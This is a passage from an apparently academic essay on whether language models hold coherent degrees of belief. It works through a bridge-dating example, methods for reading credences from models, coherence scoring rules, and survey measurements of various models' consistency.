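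The subject must also be new to the problem. A student who had read about Linda in a textbook might give the right answer from memory, which would show little about whether she could apply the rule elsewhere. In 1983 few undergraduates knew the Linda problem. The training data of language models includes many discussions of it, so their right answers may also come from memory.

Comparing groups requires them to be alike apart from the feature under study. The wheel of fortune easily meets this condition because people get their numbers by chance, so a person's upbringing doesn't affect whether she gets a 65.

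Finally, what people say about their own errors has to be informative. The doctors' dismay is evidence that they accept the conjunction rule if it came from seeing what was wrong with their answers. If they had learned to express regret whenever they were questioned, they would have looked just as dismayed when told that a correct answer was wrong. The opposite rules in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment help check for this, because a person who merely wants to please will revise her choices to fit a bad rule as readily as a good one.

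## Two conflicting demands on a language model

When a subject in one of these experiments contradicts herself, nobody supposes that she was trying to reproduce other people's contradictions. Pretraining gives a language model a task much like that. In the fifth section of their paper, *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber and colleagues argue that this makes it hard to test whether norms of rationality have any effect on a model. In outline, the argument is:

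1. A model that developers have fine-tuned for truthfulness ought to have coherent beliefs.
2. The same model ought to match the text it learned from in pretraining, and that text is incoherent.
3. Where the text is incoherent, no set of answers can meet both demands.
4. So when the model is inconsistent, it may be failing to be coherent, or it may be succeeding in matching the text.
5. The answers look the same in either case, so answers alone do not show whether the norm of coherence is effective.

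The data-fitting demand is the requirement to match the text. A model that has only been pretrained faces no conflict, because on this view the data-fitting demand is the only one that applies to it.

Hofweber and colleagues say it is "not so clear" that an inconsistent model of the fine-tuned kind is irrational. But if the norm of coherence applies, a model with incoherent beliefs breaks it and is in that respect irrational, whatever else the model achieves by doing so. Similarly, if a manager tells a waiter to be both quick and careful, and the waiter hurries and spills the soup, he has not been careful. Because of the conflict, however, we can't tell why the model broke the norm, and therefore whether the norm influenced its answers.

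### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Let *p* be the claim that a certain bridge dates from before 1800. In the training text, people who ask "Does the bridge date from before 1800?" get "yes" 70% of the time, and people who ask "Does the bridge date from 1800 or later?" get "yes" 50% of the time. All other answers are "no". The probability that the model gives to "yes" after each question serves as a simple stand-in for its credences.

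If the model only matches its text, its credences in *p* and not-*p* are 0.7 and 0.5, which add up to 1.2. Coherence requires a total of 1 but allows any split, so 0.7 and 0.3 would be coherent, and so would 0.05 and 0.95.

Pretraining pulls the model away from all of these coherent pairs. Suppose the text contains 100 answers to each question. The coherent pair that best predicts those answers is 0.6 and 0.4, but the incoherent pair 0.7 and 0.5 makes them about 67 times as probable. By the Brier score, however, 0.6 and 0.4 is closer to the truth about the bridge than 0.7 and 0.5, whatever the bridge's age.

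| The model's two credences | Total | Meets the norm? | Reading, if the text supports 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 1.2 | No | The model matches its text, so there is no sign of the norm's influence |
| 0.65 and 0.45 | 1.1 | No | Something has removed half of the excess, possibly the norm |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 1.0 | Yes | Something has removed all of the excess, possibly the norm |

A total of 1.1 breaks the norm but is still some evidence that the norm is effective. It would be no evidence at all if the text itself supported 1.1. If the text supported 1.0, a model with a total of 1.1 would be less coherent than its own training text, and nobody could put its incoherence down to faithful copying. (Halving the excess is also worth more than it sounds. It removes three quarters of the avoidable inaccuracy, since the avoidable part of the Brier score falls from 0.02 to 0.005.)

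Even when the experimenter knows what the text supports, the totals at either end of the table can be explained in other ways. A model could give a total of 1.2 even if a pull towards coherence influenced its answers. Fine-tuning might raise both credences by making the model more likely to say "yes" to anything, while the pull towards coherence lowered them by the same amount.

The credences could total 1 without any such pull. Suppose the raters know from the town's records that the bridge dates from 1780. They reward "yes" to one question and "no" to the other, and the model ends up with credences of 0.98 and 0.02. These add up to 1 even though nothing in the training compared the two answers, because the model learned two truths separately and truths are always consistent. This complicates the test, because the norm of coherence is supposed to apply to models that developers have trained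 for truth, and that training produces some coherence as a by-product. Claims that the raters know nothing about would make a better test, although a model might have learned to give 0.5 to anything unfamiliar, which also produces a total of 1.

A pretrained model's answers do not always match the frequencies in its training text. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models of four sizes on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct answer and once with a random error. The largest model gave the correct answer 59% of the probability, whereas matching the text's frequencies would give it 50%. Those frequencies are therefore only an estimate of how a model would answer if no norm influenced it.

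Experimenters do not have even that estimate for today's models. Hofweber and colleagues point out that developers do not control the training text for coherence, and that checking it afterwards is very hard. Deciding whether a large set of statements joined by "and", "or" and "not" could all be true together can take impractically long. The bridge example is easier, since it only requires counting the answers to two questions. But someone would still have to find every passage that bears on the bridge, however it is worded, in far more text than anyone could read. Hofweber and colleagues therefore propose pretraining new models on text of known consistency.

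### Good probabilities for text, bad credences for claims

A model's next-token probabilities always add up to 1, even when its credences do not. Suppose a text contains 200 exchanges about the bridge. In 100 of them, someone asks whether the bridge dates from before 1800, and the answer is "yes" in 70 and "no" in 30. In the other 100, someone asks whether it dates from 1800 or later, and the answer is "yes" in 50 and "no" in 50. A model that matches this text gives the four kinds of exchange probabilities of 0.35, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.25. These are non-negative and add up to 1, so they satisfy the axioms of probability, and someone who bet on the next exchange at these odds would not be vulnerable to a Dutch book.

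A language model assigns probabilities to pieces of text. The probability axioms relate the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as answers to the same question, because exactly one of them comes next. If one question asks whether a claim is true and another asks whether its negation is true, the axioms do not relate the probabilities of answering "yes" to each, because the answers belong to different exchanges. The axioms relate them only if someone reads each "yes" as assent to the claim being asked about.

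Hofweber and colleagues deliberately leave the link between dissenting from *p* and assenting to not-*p* out of their definition of a model's credence. A believer who does one ought to do the other to the same degree, but they treat this as a norm that a model can break. If the definition guaranteed the link, no model could have a credence of 0.7 in a claim and 0.5 in its negation, and it would be impossible to test whether models follow the norm.

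A model can also give contradictory answers when its credences are coherent. Suppose it has a credence of 0.7 in a claim and 0.3 in the claim's negation, and a program chooses each answer at random according to those probabilities, as is commonly done in chatbots. If the model is asked about the claim and its negation in separate conversations, it will say "yes" to both 21% of the time and "no" to both another 21%. It will therefore contradict itself on 42% of the pairs, although its credences add up to 1. A person who is 70% confident of the claim doesn't usually answer like this, because she can say "yes" every time she is asked about it.

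### Many speakers, each of them consistent

The incoherent text in the example comes from many people, though the example has so far treated it as the work of one incoherent author. These people may disagree with one another more often than they contradict themselves. If so, a model that imitates them all would contradict itself because it imitates one person in one conversation and another in the next.

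*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) presents a small demonstration that uses a self-contradictory encyclopedia. A program generated 10,000 articles, each listing ten statements from one imaginary author. Type A authors believe one set of statements, type B authors believe a different set, and type O authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each type was equally likely to write an article, and no article gave its author's name or type. Andreas then trained an LSTM, an older kind of neural network for text, to predict the statements.

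When the network generated articles, 31% were consistent with an author of type A, 33% with type B, and the remaining 36% only with type O, which is close to the even split in the training articles. The generated articles constantly contradicted one another, but each mostly kept to one author's views. Andreas also found that a simple classifier could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state five tokens into an article. He could also choose the type of author. When he started the network from the average internal state for type A articles, it produced type A statements 89% of the time.

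Andreas concludes that there is no reason to expect such a model as a whole to have a belief about a disputed claim, and that only the authors it imitates have beliefs.

A similar mix of authors would explain the answers about the bridge. Suppose that 50% of the people who answer think the bridge is older than 1800, 30% think it is not, and 20% say "yes" to any question. Then 70% say "yes" to the question about an earlier date, and 50% say "yes" to the question about a later date. The total is 1.2, which exceeds 1 by the share of people who say "yes" to both. Without them, the total would be 1 as long as the same mix of people answered both questions, however much they disagreed. Consistent speakers can produce 1.2 only if different groups answer the two questions. For instance, the question about an earlier date might come up mostly on a site for tourists, where 70% believe the bridge is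 older, and the other question mostly on an engineers' forum, where only 50% do.

Asking a model both questions in one conversation should show whether it is copying people who contradict themselves or people who disagree with each other. If it imitates consistent speakers, its first answer indicates which kind of speaker it is imitating, so its second answer should fit the first. If it has learned from people who agree to everything, some of the contradictions should remain. But consistent answers would not show that a norm of coherence is effective in the model, because most documents are fairly consistent from beginning to end, and matching the text would produce the same consistency.

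There is some evidence that real models adapt to a speaker in this way. In an experiment Andreas describes, Stephanie Lin and colleagues asked models questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. About 38% of the answers were truthful after a standard introduction, 58% after one that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and below 20% after one full of conspiracy theories. Neither of the last two introductions contained information about the questions. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) describes a more controlled experiment, with small models trained from scratch on arithmetic written by imaginary agents, some more truthful than others. When several agents in the data had similar truthful habits, the models gave the true answer a higher probability when continuing text by a more truthful agent. Without such a group, the results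 varied widely.

Imitating consistent speakers does not explain every contradiction. Andreas also quotes a first-person passage, generated by a model from the GPT-3 family, whose narrator says they had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, and then says she always made it. Few human authors would write this. Andreas interprets such errors as failures to keep track of a single author.

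The norm against contradiction applies to one thinker at a time. Two historians who disagree about the bridge do not violate this norm, and neither does a library that holds both their books. If the explanation is right for some contradictions, a pretrained model would in those cases be more like the library than like a single thinker, and a total of 1.2 would not show that any one thinker was incoherent.

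That defence is weaker for chatbots, because their developers try to give them one voice. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) treats pretrained models as mixtures of personas and describes consistency as a strong aim of later training. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) hold that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. Whether this character's opinions are consistent with one another is less clear. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) discusses the hypothesis that the Assistant is assembled from fragments of many speakers and may be a patchwork of their values.

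In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) measured how consistently chatbots keep to one position. They put each of 175 questions to a model 20 times and had another language model group the answers by position, counting two positions as different if no single agent could sincerely hold both. Leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged about 1.06 positions per question, where 1 means the same position every time and 2 means an even split between two. Models fine-tuned on narrow sets of bad examples had averages up to 2.3 times as high. One of them, fine-tuned on insecure code, gave five incompatible accounts of itself when asked 20 times who it was.

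The result suggests that the leading models now answer largely as a single speaker would, rather than as a crowd, at least on questions like these. Graham and colleagues do not claim to have shown that these models are coherent. A coherent model can also give varying answers when a question is ambiguous or when it has no preference, so they chose short, clear questions with high stakes or an obviously desirable answer, in order to detect only glaring conflicts. As an example of a model having no preference, they cite an experiment by Khan and colleagues on choices between saving people of different nationalities. When the experimenters offered a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

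In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher Chalmers argues that a user talks to a "quasi-agent" tied to one thread of conversation, not to the model as such. On that view, conflicting answers in separate conversations come from two quasi-agents that disagree. To test whether one quasi-agent contradicts itself, an experimenter would have to ask both questions in the same thread, where the second answer may simply be based on the first.

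### A norm, or only a cause?

There is a different reason to doubt that a model ought to match its text. Perhaps pretraining merely causes the model to match the text, without obliging it to. A child whose parents lie to him will have false beliefs because of his upbringing, but he was never obliged to believe whatever they said. If training text is like an upbringing, the only demand on the model is to be consistent, and an inconsistent model fails to meet it. The text explains why the model fails, but matching the text does not satisfy any other demand.

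Hofweber and colleagues' account of function offers an answer. On their account, fine-tuning gives a model's internal states an additional function, and those states keep their original function of predicting text. They also distinguish a thin sense of "rational", in which a system is rational if it does what it is supposed to do, from the sense that interests them, which concerns beliefs and other internal states. Matching the text belongs with the thin sense. It is a standard of good working order, like the one a slow clock fails to meet, so the conflict is between that standard and a norm of rationality, not between two norms of rationality.

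The original demand, that the model match the probabilities of the text, probably does not survive fine-tuning intact. Hofweber and colleagues themselves say that fine-tuning moves the next-token probabilities away from those of the text and towards those that earn more reward. Developers who want a truthful assistant use pretraining as a step towards it, and do not want the finished model to match the text. They do often penalise a model during fine-tuning for moving too far from the probabilities it started with, but mainly to keep its writing fluent and to stop it from exploiting flaws in the reward, not to preserve claims on the internet about the bridge.

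For a chatbot, then, the training text looks more like a cause of inconsistency than a standard that inconsistent answers meet. This weakens the case for a conflict of norms, but testing is still difficult. Whether the text acts as a norm or only as a cause, an experimenter needs to know how it affects the answers. Likewise, a doctor testing a diet must know what the patient would have weighed without it, whether or not the patient's appetite was reasonable.

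### Do people escape the conflict?

Hofweber and colleagues say that the conflict "does not seem to carry over to human rationality", because people "learn from a coherent world". People's evidence may point in different directions, but the world it is about contains no contradictions, so someone who wants to represent the world correctly has reason to be coherent.

However, people also learn from one another. Hardly anyone with an opinion about the age of a bridge has examined the stonework; most have heard it from guides, teachers and neighbours, who disagree. The text that a model learns from is also about the same coherent world, in which the bridge has one date even if tourists and engineers disagree about it. So the coherence of the world behind the evidence cannot distinguish people from models.

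The reply is better if it concerns what counts as success. A visitor who wants to know when the bridge was built gains nothing by reproducing the proportions of townspeople who say "yes" to each question, 70% for one and 50% for the other, whereas pretraining rewards a model for reproducing them. This difference between people and pretrained models is real, but it is much smaller for a model that developers have fine-tuned for truth, since that model is also rewarded for getting the answer right, even though it was first trained to reproduce what people say.

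The visitor can also go and look for a date on the keystone, which a model with only text cannot do. Such contact with the world lets people correct their beliefs without relying on what others say. It also makes contradictory beliefs a practical problem, for example when someone who half believes that a shop is open and half believes that it is shut has to decide whether to walk there.

People are under other demands when they speak. A dinner guest who wants to be polite to both hosts may agree that the soup was delicious and, a minute later, that it was rather salty. The wish to be informative may similarly lie behind some answers about Linda. Such demands can make a person with coherent beliefs give incoherent answers, but experimenters can often remove them. Hofweber and colleagues cannot separate speech from belief so easily in a model, because their method takes the model's credences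 from its answers. They accept that the method would not work for a model that had learned to lie.

Some pressures seem to affect human beliefs as well as speech. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment by Dan Kahan and colleagues in which people read a table of results that supported one conclusion at a glance and the opposite one after a calculation. The table was about a skin cream for some people and a ban on guns for others. People's politics interfered with their arithmetic when the correct answer about guns was unwelcome, and skill with numbers could help them explain that answer away. The pressure to follow the evidence and the pressure to stay loyal to their side both affected what they concluded.

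Hofweber and colleagues could reply that loyalty is not a norm on belief, only a cause of error. But a critic can then say the same about a chatbot's training text. It is hard to define a demand so that models face a conflict and people don't. If every learned pressure counts as a demand, people face conflicts too, and if learned pressures are only causes, a fine-tuned model has just one demand to meet. Models do differ from people in that developers optimised them, directly and at enormous scale, to match other people's words. In principle this makes models easier to study, since their training text is on record and nobody has a transcript of everything a person has heard.

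### Rationality as learned appropriateness

Leibo and colleagues go further and describe people as predictors of patterns. In their theory, a person has something like a language model in her brain, trained on her culture. She acts by completing a pattern, in effect predicting what someone like her would do in the circumstances and then doing it. They call a behaviour normative when a widespread convention of approving and disapproving encourages it.

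They apply this to rationality as well. For them, listing one's options, working out the consequences and choosing the option with the highest expected value is one script among many. People learn it from others and use it where it is appropriate. An economist whose paper violates the axioms of expected utility can expect a rejection, so the script is in force among economists. Each community has its own standards for what counts as a good argument or relevant evidence, and being rational means thinking in line with those standards.

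The theory predicts that people will reason logically in some settings and not in others. As support, Leibo and colleagues cite people's uneven use of one simple form of inference: if the bridge were older than 1800, it would be on the map of 1790; it is not on the map, so it is not older than 1800. People often fail to draw inferences of this form in abstract laboratory puzzles, but they commonly use and understand them in arguments. The theory also fits skills that work without explicit reasoning. Hadza bow makers in Tanzania make effective hunting bows, yet the experts among them did not know about some of the design trade-offs, and many explained their choices by saying things like "it is the Hadza way".

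Leibo and colleagues report no new experiments. They argue that their theory explains existing findings with one mechanism, whereas theories of rational choice need both a drive to maximise and a separate account of what people want. It is hard to judge which explanation is simpler, because the single mechanism includes everything it has already learned from a culture.

The accuracy argument is a problem for Leibo and colleagues' account as a theory of which norms apply. A community might applaud people who hold credences of 0.7 and 0.5 in a claim and its negation, but approval would not make those credences as accurate as 0.6 and 0.4. Leibo and colleagues could answer that communities teach people to care about accuracy, and they do say that scientific communities have evolved norms for settling disputes by appeal to the physical world. That answer would challenge the aim of accuracy, from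 which Joyce's argument starts, and the argument was never meant to persuade someone who has no interest in the truth. But someone who has that aim, wherever she got it, has a reason to be coherent that does not depend on her community's approval.

The theory is more useful for explaining how a norm becomes effective. Leibo and colleagues define an agent as sensitive to disapproval of an act if adding memories of someone disapproving of it would make the agent less likely to do it. An experimenter could run a similar test on a model by adding a remark to the conversation that criticises somebody for self-contradiction, and checking whether the total for the bridge moves from 1.2 towards 1.

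Their view also suggests that the training text can support coherence as well as undermine it. People contradict themselves and one another in writing, but they also complain about contradictions, apologise for them and withdraw claims because of them. A model that learns to predict this text learns both the contradictions and the practice of objecting to them. Suppose that habits of consistency learned from arguments on other subjects lowered the model's credences about the bridge to 0.6 and 0.4. The norm would then have changed the answers even though it came from the text. An experimenter who treated everything the model had learned from text as the baseline would subtract the influence she was looking for. The baseline should therefore include only what the model learned from text about the bridge.

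## Reading degrees of belief from a model and scoring their coherence

The bridge example used the probability of "yes" to stand for the model's credence. For a real model, that choice needs justification, because a credence is a degree of belief in a claim, and a language model computes probabilities only for tokens. A model that is sure Paris is in France might still give "France" a probability of only 0.5 after the words "Paris is in", since some texts continue with "northern France" or "chaos".

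### The Minimal Assent Connection

Hofweber and colleagues propose a method they call the Minimal Assent Connection. An experimenter asks the model "Is it the case that *p*?" and works out how likely the model is to agree. For example, the model might reply "yes" with probability 0.54, "no" with probability 0.36, and something else with probability 0.10.

The simplest proposal is that the model's credence in *p* is the probability of "yes", here 0.54. This is too low, because a model can also agree by replying "indeed" or "I couldn't agree more". The experimenter could force the model to choose between "yes" and "no", but that means altering the prompt or the model. Hofweber and colleagues prefer to add up the probabilities of all the replies that amount to agreement, and they call the total as(*p*). The probability of a longer reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each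 given the ones before it. If 0.04 of the remaining 0.10 goes to other ways of agreeing, as(*p*) is 0.58.

Even this total is too low. The last 0.06 goes to replies that avoid the question, such as a refusal to discuss the subject. These reveal nothing about whether the model believes *p*, yet they take probability away from agreement, and a model that refused half the time could never have a credence above 0.5. The final definition therefore compares agreement only with disagreement. If ds(*p*) is the total probability of all the replies that amount to "no", then

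cr(*p*) = as(*p*) / (as(*p*) + ds(*p*)).

In the example this is 0.58 / (0.58 + 0.36), or about 0.62. Listing every way of agreeing is laborious, so Hofweber and colleagues also allow the Yes-No approximation, which counts only "yes" and "no". It gives 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.36) = 0.6. Experimenters would have to check how close the approximation is for a real model.

Because the formula leaves out refusals, it can give the same credence to a model that nearly always refuses and one that nearly always answers. If a model refused 99% of the time and gave "yes" a probability of 0.006 and "no" a probability of 0.004, its credence would also be 0.6.

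Hedged replies are another difficulty. "I am quite sure that the bridge is older than 1800" expresses agreement but also comments on the model's own confidence. Hofweber and colleagues leave such replies out of both totals. They think that a model ought to say "I am quite sure" only when its credence is high, and nobody could test whether it does if those replies helped determine the credence. But if a chatbot hedges most of its answers, its credences are then based on only the few that remain. The wording of the question also matters, since a model may respond differently to "Is it true that *p*?" and so have two credences in one claim.

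A more serious problem affects the models that coherence norms are supposed to apply to. Suppose a model's internal states represent a claim as 70% likely, and raters reward correct answers. The model gets the most reward by always saying "yes", so training pushes the probability of "yes" towards 1. A person would also always say "yes", but would still be only 70% confident. Hofweber and colleagues assume that the probability of "yes" rises with the strength of the belief, other things being equal, but fine-tuning for correct answers may violate that condition. The measured credences in a claim and its negation would then be exaggerated but could still add up to 1.

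Many current models also write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This reasoning usually settles the answer, so the probability of "yes" afterwards is close to 0 or 1, even though a different chain might have led to the opposite answer. An experimenter could average over many chains, or turn the reasoning off and measure a way of answering that users may never see. Both methods require the model's token probabilities, which companies often don't publish.

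### Other ways to read a credence

The easiest alternative is to ask the model for a number, which works with any chatbot, including one that reasons before answering. However, an answer of "0.7" is itself more text from the model, and it may express a belief about a chance rather than the strength of a belief.

One can also ask the model the yes-or-no question many times and count the answers. This estimates the same ratio as the Minimal Assent Connection but doesn't require access to the token probabilities, and the model can reason afresh each time. However, the estimates are imprecise. With 100 answers to each question and a true credence near 0.6, the sum of the credences in a claim and its negation has a standard error of about 0.07. Reducing that to 0.01 would take nearly 5,000 answers to each question.

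These readings can differ for the same model. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested Qwen3.8-27B, a model with public weights, on 160 short texts. Each text had three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. For example, a passage might support a sentence, contradict it or leave it open. Li and colleagues asked the model whether each label applied and, separately, whether it did not, which made 480 pairs of questions. They read the model's credences both from the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first token, with the model's reasoning turned off, and from probabilities that the model stated. They also tested Jev, a commercial model built to return a probability instead of text.

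| Reading | Average distance of the pair's sum from 1 | Average sum | Both answers on the same side of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, first token | 0.293 | 0.74 | 42% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, stated probability | 0.122 | 1.05 | 12% |
| Jev | 0.064 | 1.05 | 7% |

The first-token reading, in effect the Yes-No approximation, makes Qwen look more than twice as incoherent as its stated probabilities do, and in the opposite direction. By that reading, the model favoured "no" for both a statement and its negation in 196 of the 480 pairs. Difficulty with the word "not" does not explain this, because the model was just as unlikely to answer "yes" when Li and colleagues replaced "not" with a choice between the other two labels. Some of the measured incoherence may therefore come from how the model's beliefs, if it has any, relate to the word "yes".

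A third approach is to measure a model's degrees of belief from its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Researchers train a probe, a small program that uses the activations to predict something, such as whether a statement is true. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, trained probes on 12 models to sort statements into true, false and neither. The "neither" group contained statements about invented things, such as a town that does not exist. The researchers took the probability that a probe gave to "true" as the model's credence. They then checked whether the credences for two statements fitted the credence for a conditional joining them, of the form "Given *x*, *P*".

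At most 0.21% of the pairs were exactly coherent, but the typical adjustment needed to make a pair coherent was small: about 1.5 percentage points per probability for the locations of cities, 5.2 for medical treatments and 6.2 for the meanings of words. The rules for conditionals came from a three-valued logic, so these figures are not comparable with those for ordinary conditional probability. A second kind of probe gave broadly similar results, while a third found larger departures from coherence. Dies and colleagues describe the readings as estimates of credences rather than direct observations. The probes also learned from labels that were consistent with one another, so some of the coherence may come from the probes rather than the models.

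Readings that disagree may still be imperfect measures of one thing. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) describes a way to test this. Researchers put many different prompts to a model about each case and try to find a single number for the case from which they can reconstruct all the answers. If they succeed, it is useful to treat the model as having a belief of that strength. If no such number exists, it is doubtful that the model has a single credence in the claim. The paper also notes that people are imperfect at turning vague beliefs into numbers, and that how they are asked can affect the number they give.

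### How to score coherence

Once a researcher has chosen a reading, she can check it against the probability axioms. The table gives the usual checks. Let *p* be the claim that the bridge dates from before 1800 and *q* the claim that it is made of stone, and suppose the model's credence is 0.6 in *p* and 0.5 in *q*.

| Check | Requirement | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | The credences in *p* and not-*p* add up to 1 | Not-*p* must get 0.4 |
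| Conjunction | "*p* and *q*" gets no more than the lower of the two credences, and no less than their sum minus 1 | "*p* and *q*" must get between 0.1 and 0.5 |
| Disjunction | "*p* or *q*" gets no less than the higher credence, and no more than their sum or 1 | "*p* or *q*" must get between 0.6 and 1 |
| Entailment | If *p* entails *r*, then *r* gets at least as much as *p* | "It dates from before 1900" must get at least 0.6 |
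| Conditional probability | The credence in *p*, times the credence in *q* given *p*, equals the credence in "*p* and *q*" | If *q* given *p* gets 0.7, "*p* and *q*" must get 0.42 |

The subjects who ranked "feminist bank teller" above "bank teller" failed the conjunction check.

The simplest measure of a violation is the distance from the required value. By this measure, credences of 0.5 and 0.6 in a claim and its negation are as bad as 0.89 and 0.01, since both pairs miss 1 by 0.1. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, object to this. They treat the credences as prices in a betting market of a fixed size and calculate the largest profit that a trader could guarantee herself by betting against them. For a claim and its negation with credences *a* and *b*, the profit is

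−2 log(√(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*)).

With the market's size set at $1, the trader makes about 1 cent from credences of 0.5 and 0.6 but nearly 6 cents from credences of 0.89 and 0.01. She makes about 4 cents from the credences in the original bridge example, 0.7 and 0.5, whatever the bridge's age.

Betting can also combine all the checks. Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of credences satisfies the axioms if and only if no combination of bets against them guarantees a profit. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) uses this theorem to give a model one score that covers every consequence of the axioms for the claims in question.

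A model can easily pass a single check for the wrong reasons. A model that answered 0.5 to everything would pass the first four checks in the table and fail only the last, because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5. Very confident models also have an advantage, because if a model gives almost every claim a credence near 0 or 1, and almost always gives the negation a credence near the opposite extreme, the two will almost always sum to nearly 1. Li and colleagues therefore also compared Jev and Qwen on pairs where the two models had similar credences in the statement, and Jev was still more coherent.

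A model may imitate different speakers in different conversations, so it also matters whether researchers ask the questions separately or together. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) describes tests of both kinds, and *Revealed Rationality* recommends giving the model one role for a whole batch of questions.

### Measurements from 2024

These studies used models that are now old, but they established methods that later work still uses. In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested entailment with outright answers instead of credences. They asked models separately whether, for instance, birds have wings, whether a blackbird is a bird, and whether blackbirds have wings. They discarded 593 of their 1,289 triples as mislabelled or unclear. A model's score was the share of triples in which it accepted the third statement, counting only those in which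 it accepted the first two.

GPT-4 scored 84.7%, GPT-3.5 scored 75.3%, and three of Anthropic's older models ranged from 72.6% to 88.6%. Even the best model rejected the conclusion in more than a tenth of the cases. But a model that has learned the facts about blackbirds gets full marks without drawing any inference, and coherence did correlate strongly with accuracy across the models (0.83). Mistral-7B, a pretrained model, and its fine-tuned version have identical scores, to a tenth of a percentage point on several measures. Ward and colleagues put the questions to the two models in different formats, so the match may be a reporting error and may not show that fine-tuning makes no difference.

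Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked four models to state probabilities for 24 pairs of events and their combinations, such as a day in England being rainy, cold, or both. They combined the answers into sums that must equal zero if the answers are coherent. One sum is the probability of *A*, plus that of "*B* but not *A*", minus that of "*A* or *B*". Sums with as many added terms as subtracted ones were near zero, those with one extra added term were above zero, and those with two extra were higher still. People's answers show the same pattern. Larger models were less incoherent, but none was fully coherent.

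The pattern is what one would expect if each answer were a coherent probability pulled towards 0.5. Suppose that every probability shrinks to 0.8 times its value plus 0.1. If the underlying probabilities in the sum above are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, the answers are 0.34, 0.26 and 0.5, and the sum is 0.1 instead of zero. The sum grows by 0.1 for each added term beyond the number subtracted. Zhu and Griffiths favour a model of human judgment in which this happens because people imagine a few examples of an event and combine the result with a prior expectation near 0.5. They suggest that training to predict the next word leads language models to do something similar, but concede that a rival account, which attributes the pattern to random noise, also fits the answers.

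This kind of shrinkage does not affect the result of the negation check. Probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 become 0.34 and 0.66, which still add up to 1. Li and colleagues cite a later comparison with human judges in which GPT-5 passed the negation check almost perfectly. Earlier models did worse, but a model can pass this check while its other probabilities remain incoherent.

Paleka and colleagues tested models on real forecasting questions about events after the models' training data ended. They counted a set of answers as a failure if it was at least as exploitable as a credence of 0.5 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation. On questions from forecasting websites, o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, failed 58% of the checks for negation, 48% for disjunction, 41% for conditional probability, 27% for entailment and 24% for conjunction.

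Forecasters that did better on the conditional probability check also made more accurate forecasts. The correlation between incoherence on this check and Brier score was 0.92 on the website questions. For the negation check, it was 0.60 on those questions but −0.36 on questions drawn from news articles. These correlations are rough because there were so few forecasters, but they suggest that some checks predict a model's forecasting accuracy much better than others.

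### Newer models

The most recent measurements come from Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, who compared seven models on problems about invented people, places and companies. In one problem, several sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and the model sees how often some of them were right in the past. A source is either careful or careless. In separate conversations, the model states the probability that the plant will close, the probability that a certain newspaper is careful, and the probability that the plant will close in each of the two cases. The correct answers fit together like this:

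0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Here 0.258 is the probability that the newspaper is careful, and 0.114 is the probability that it closes if it is careful. The corresponding probabilities for a careless newspaper are 0.742 and 0.374. The calculation uses the law of total probability, which combines the negation and conditional probability checks.

Potash measured the gap between the two sides in log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), which gives more weight to differences near 0 and 1. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. He also put some of the questions in three wordings, to separate answers that merely vary with the wording from answers that conflict under every wording. Averaging three wordings removes only part of the variation, so he subtracted an estimate of the rest. For GLM 5.3, for example, this correction lowers the persistent gap from about 0.33 to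 0.11.

| Model (developer) | Average gap | Gap that persists across wordings | Variation with wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| GLM 5.3 (Z.ai) | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
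| Claude Haiku 5.5 (Anthropic) | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 |

(The persistent gap can exceed the average gap because it comes from a subset of the problems and gives more weight to large violations.)

The two best models were off by less than 2 percentage points on average. Gemini and GLM have the same average gap, but GLM's answers mostly scatter around coherent values, so asking repeatedly and averaging would reduce its gap, whereas Gemini's answers would still conflict. The first column is based on only 90 problems, and the others on only 83 sets of reworded questions. The persistent gap is clearly above zero only for GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku.

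All seven models were almost perfectly coherent on the simpler problems when the prompt gave every probability as a number. They did worst when the prompt used words such as "usually" and the claim had several parts that all had to be true. On those problems the average gap was 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.80 for Haiku. Models that reasoned at greater length were not more coherent. GPT-6.1 Sol used about 400 tokens of reasoning per answer, and DeepSeek used about 16,900.

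Because the problems have correct answers, Potash could score accuracy separately. In every model, answers with larger gaps tended to be less accurate. This is partly because when two routes to the same probability disagree, at least one must be wrong. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, though, since both routes can lead to the same wrong number.

### Why a score does not show that a norm is effective

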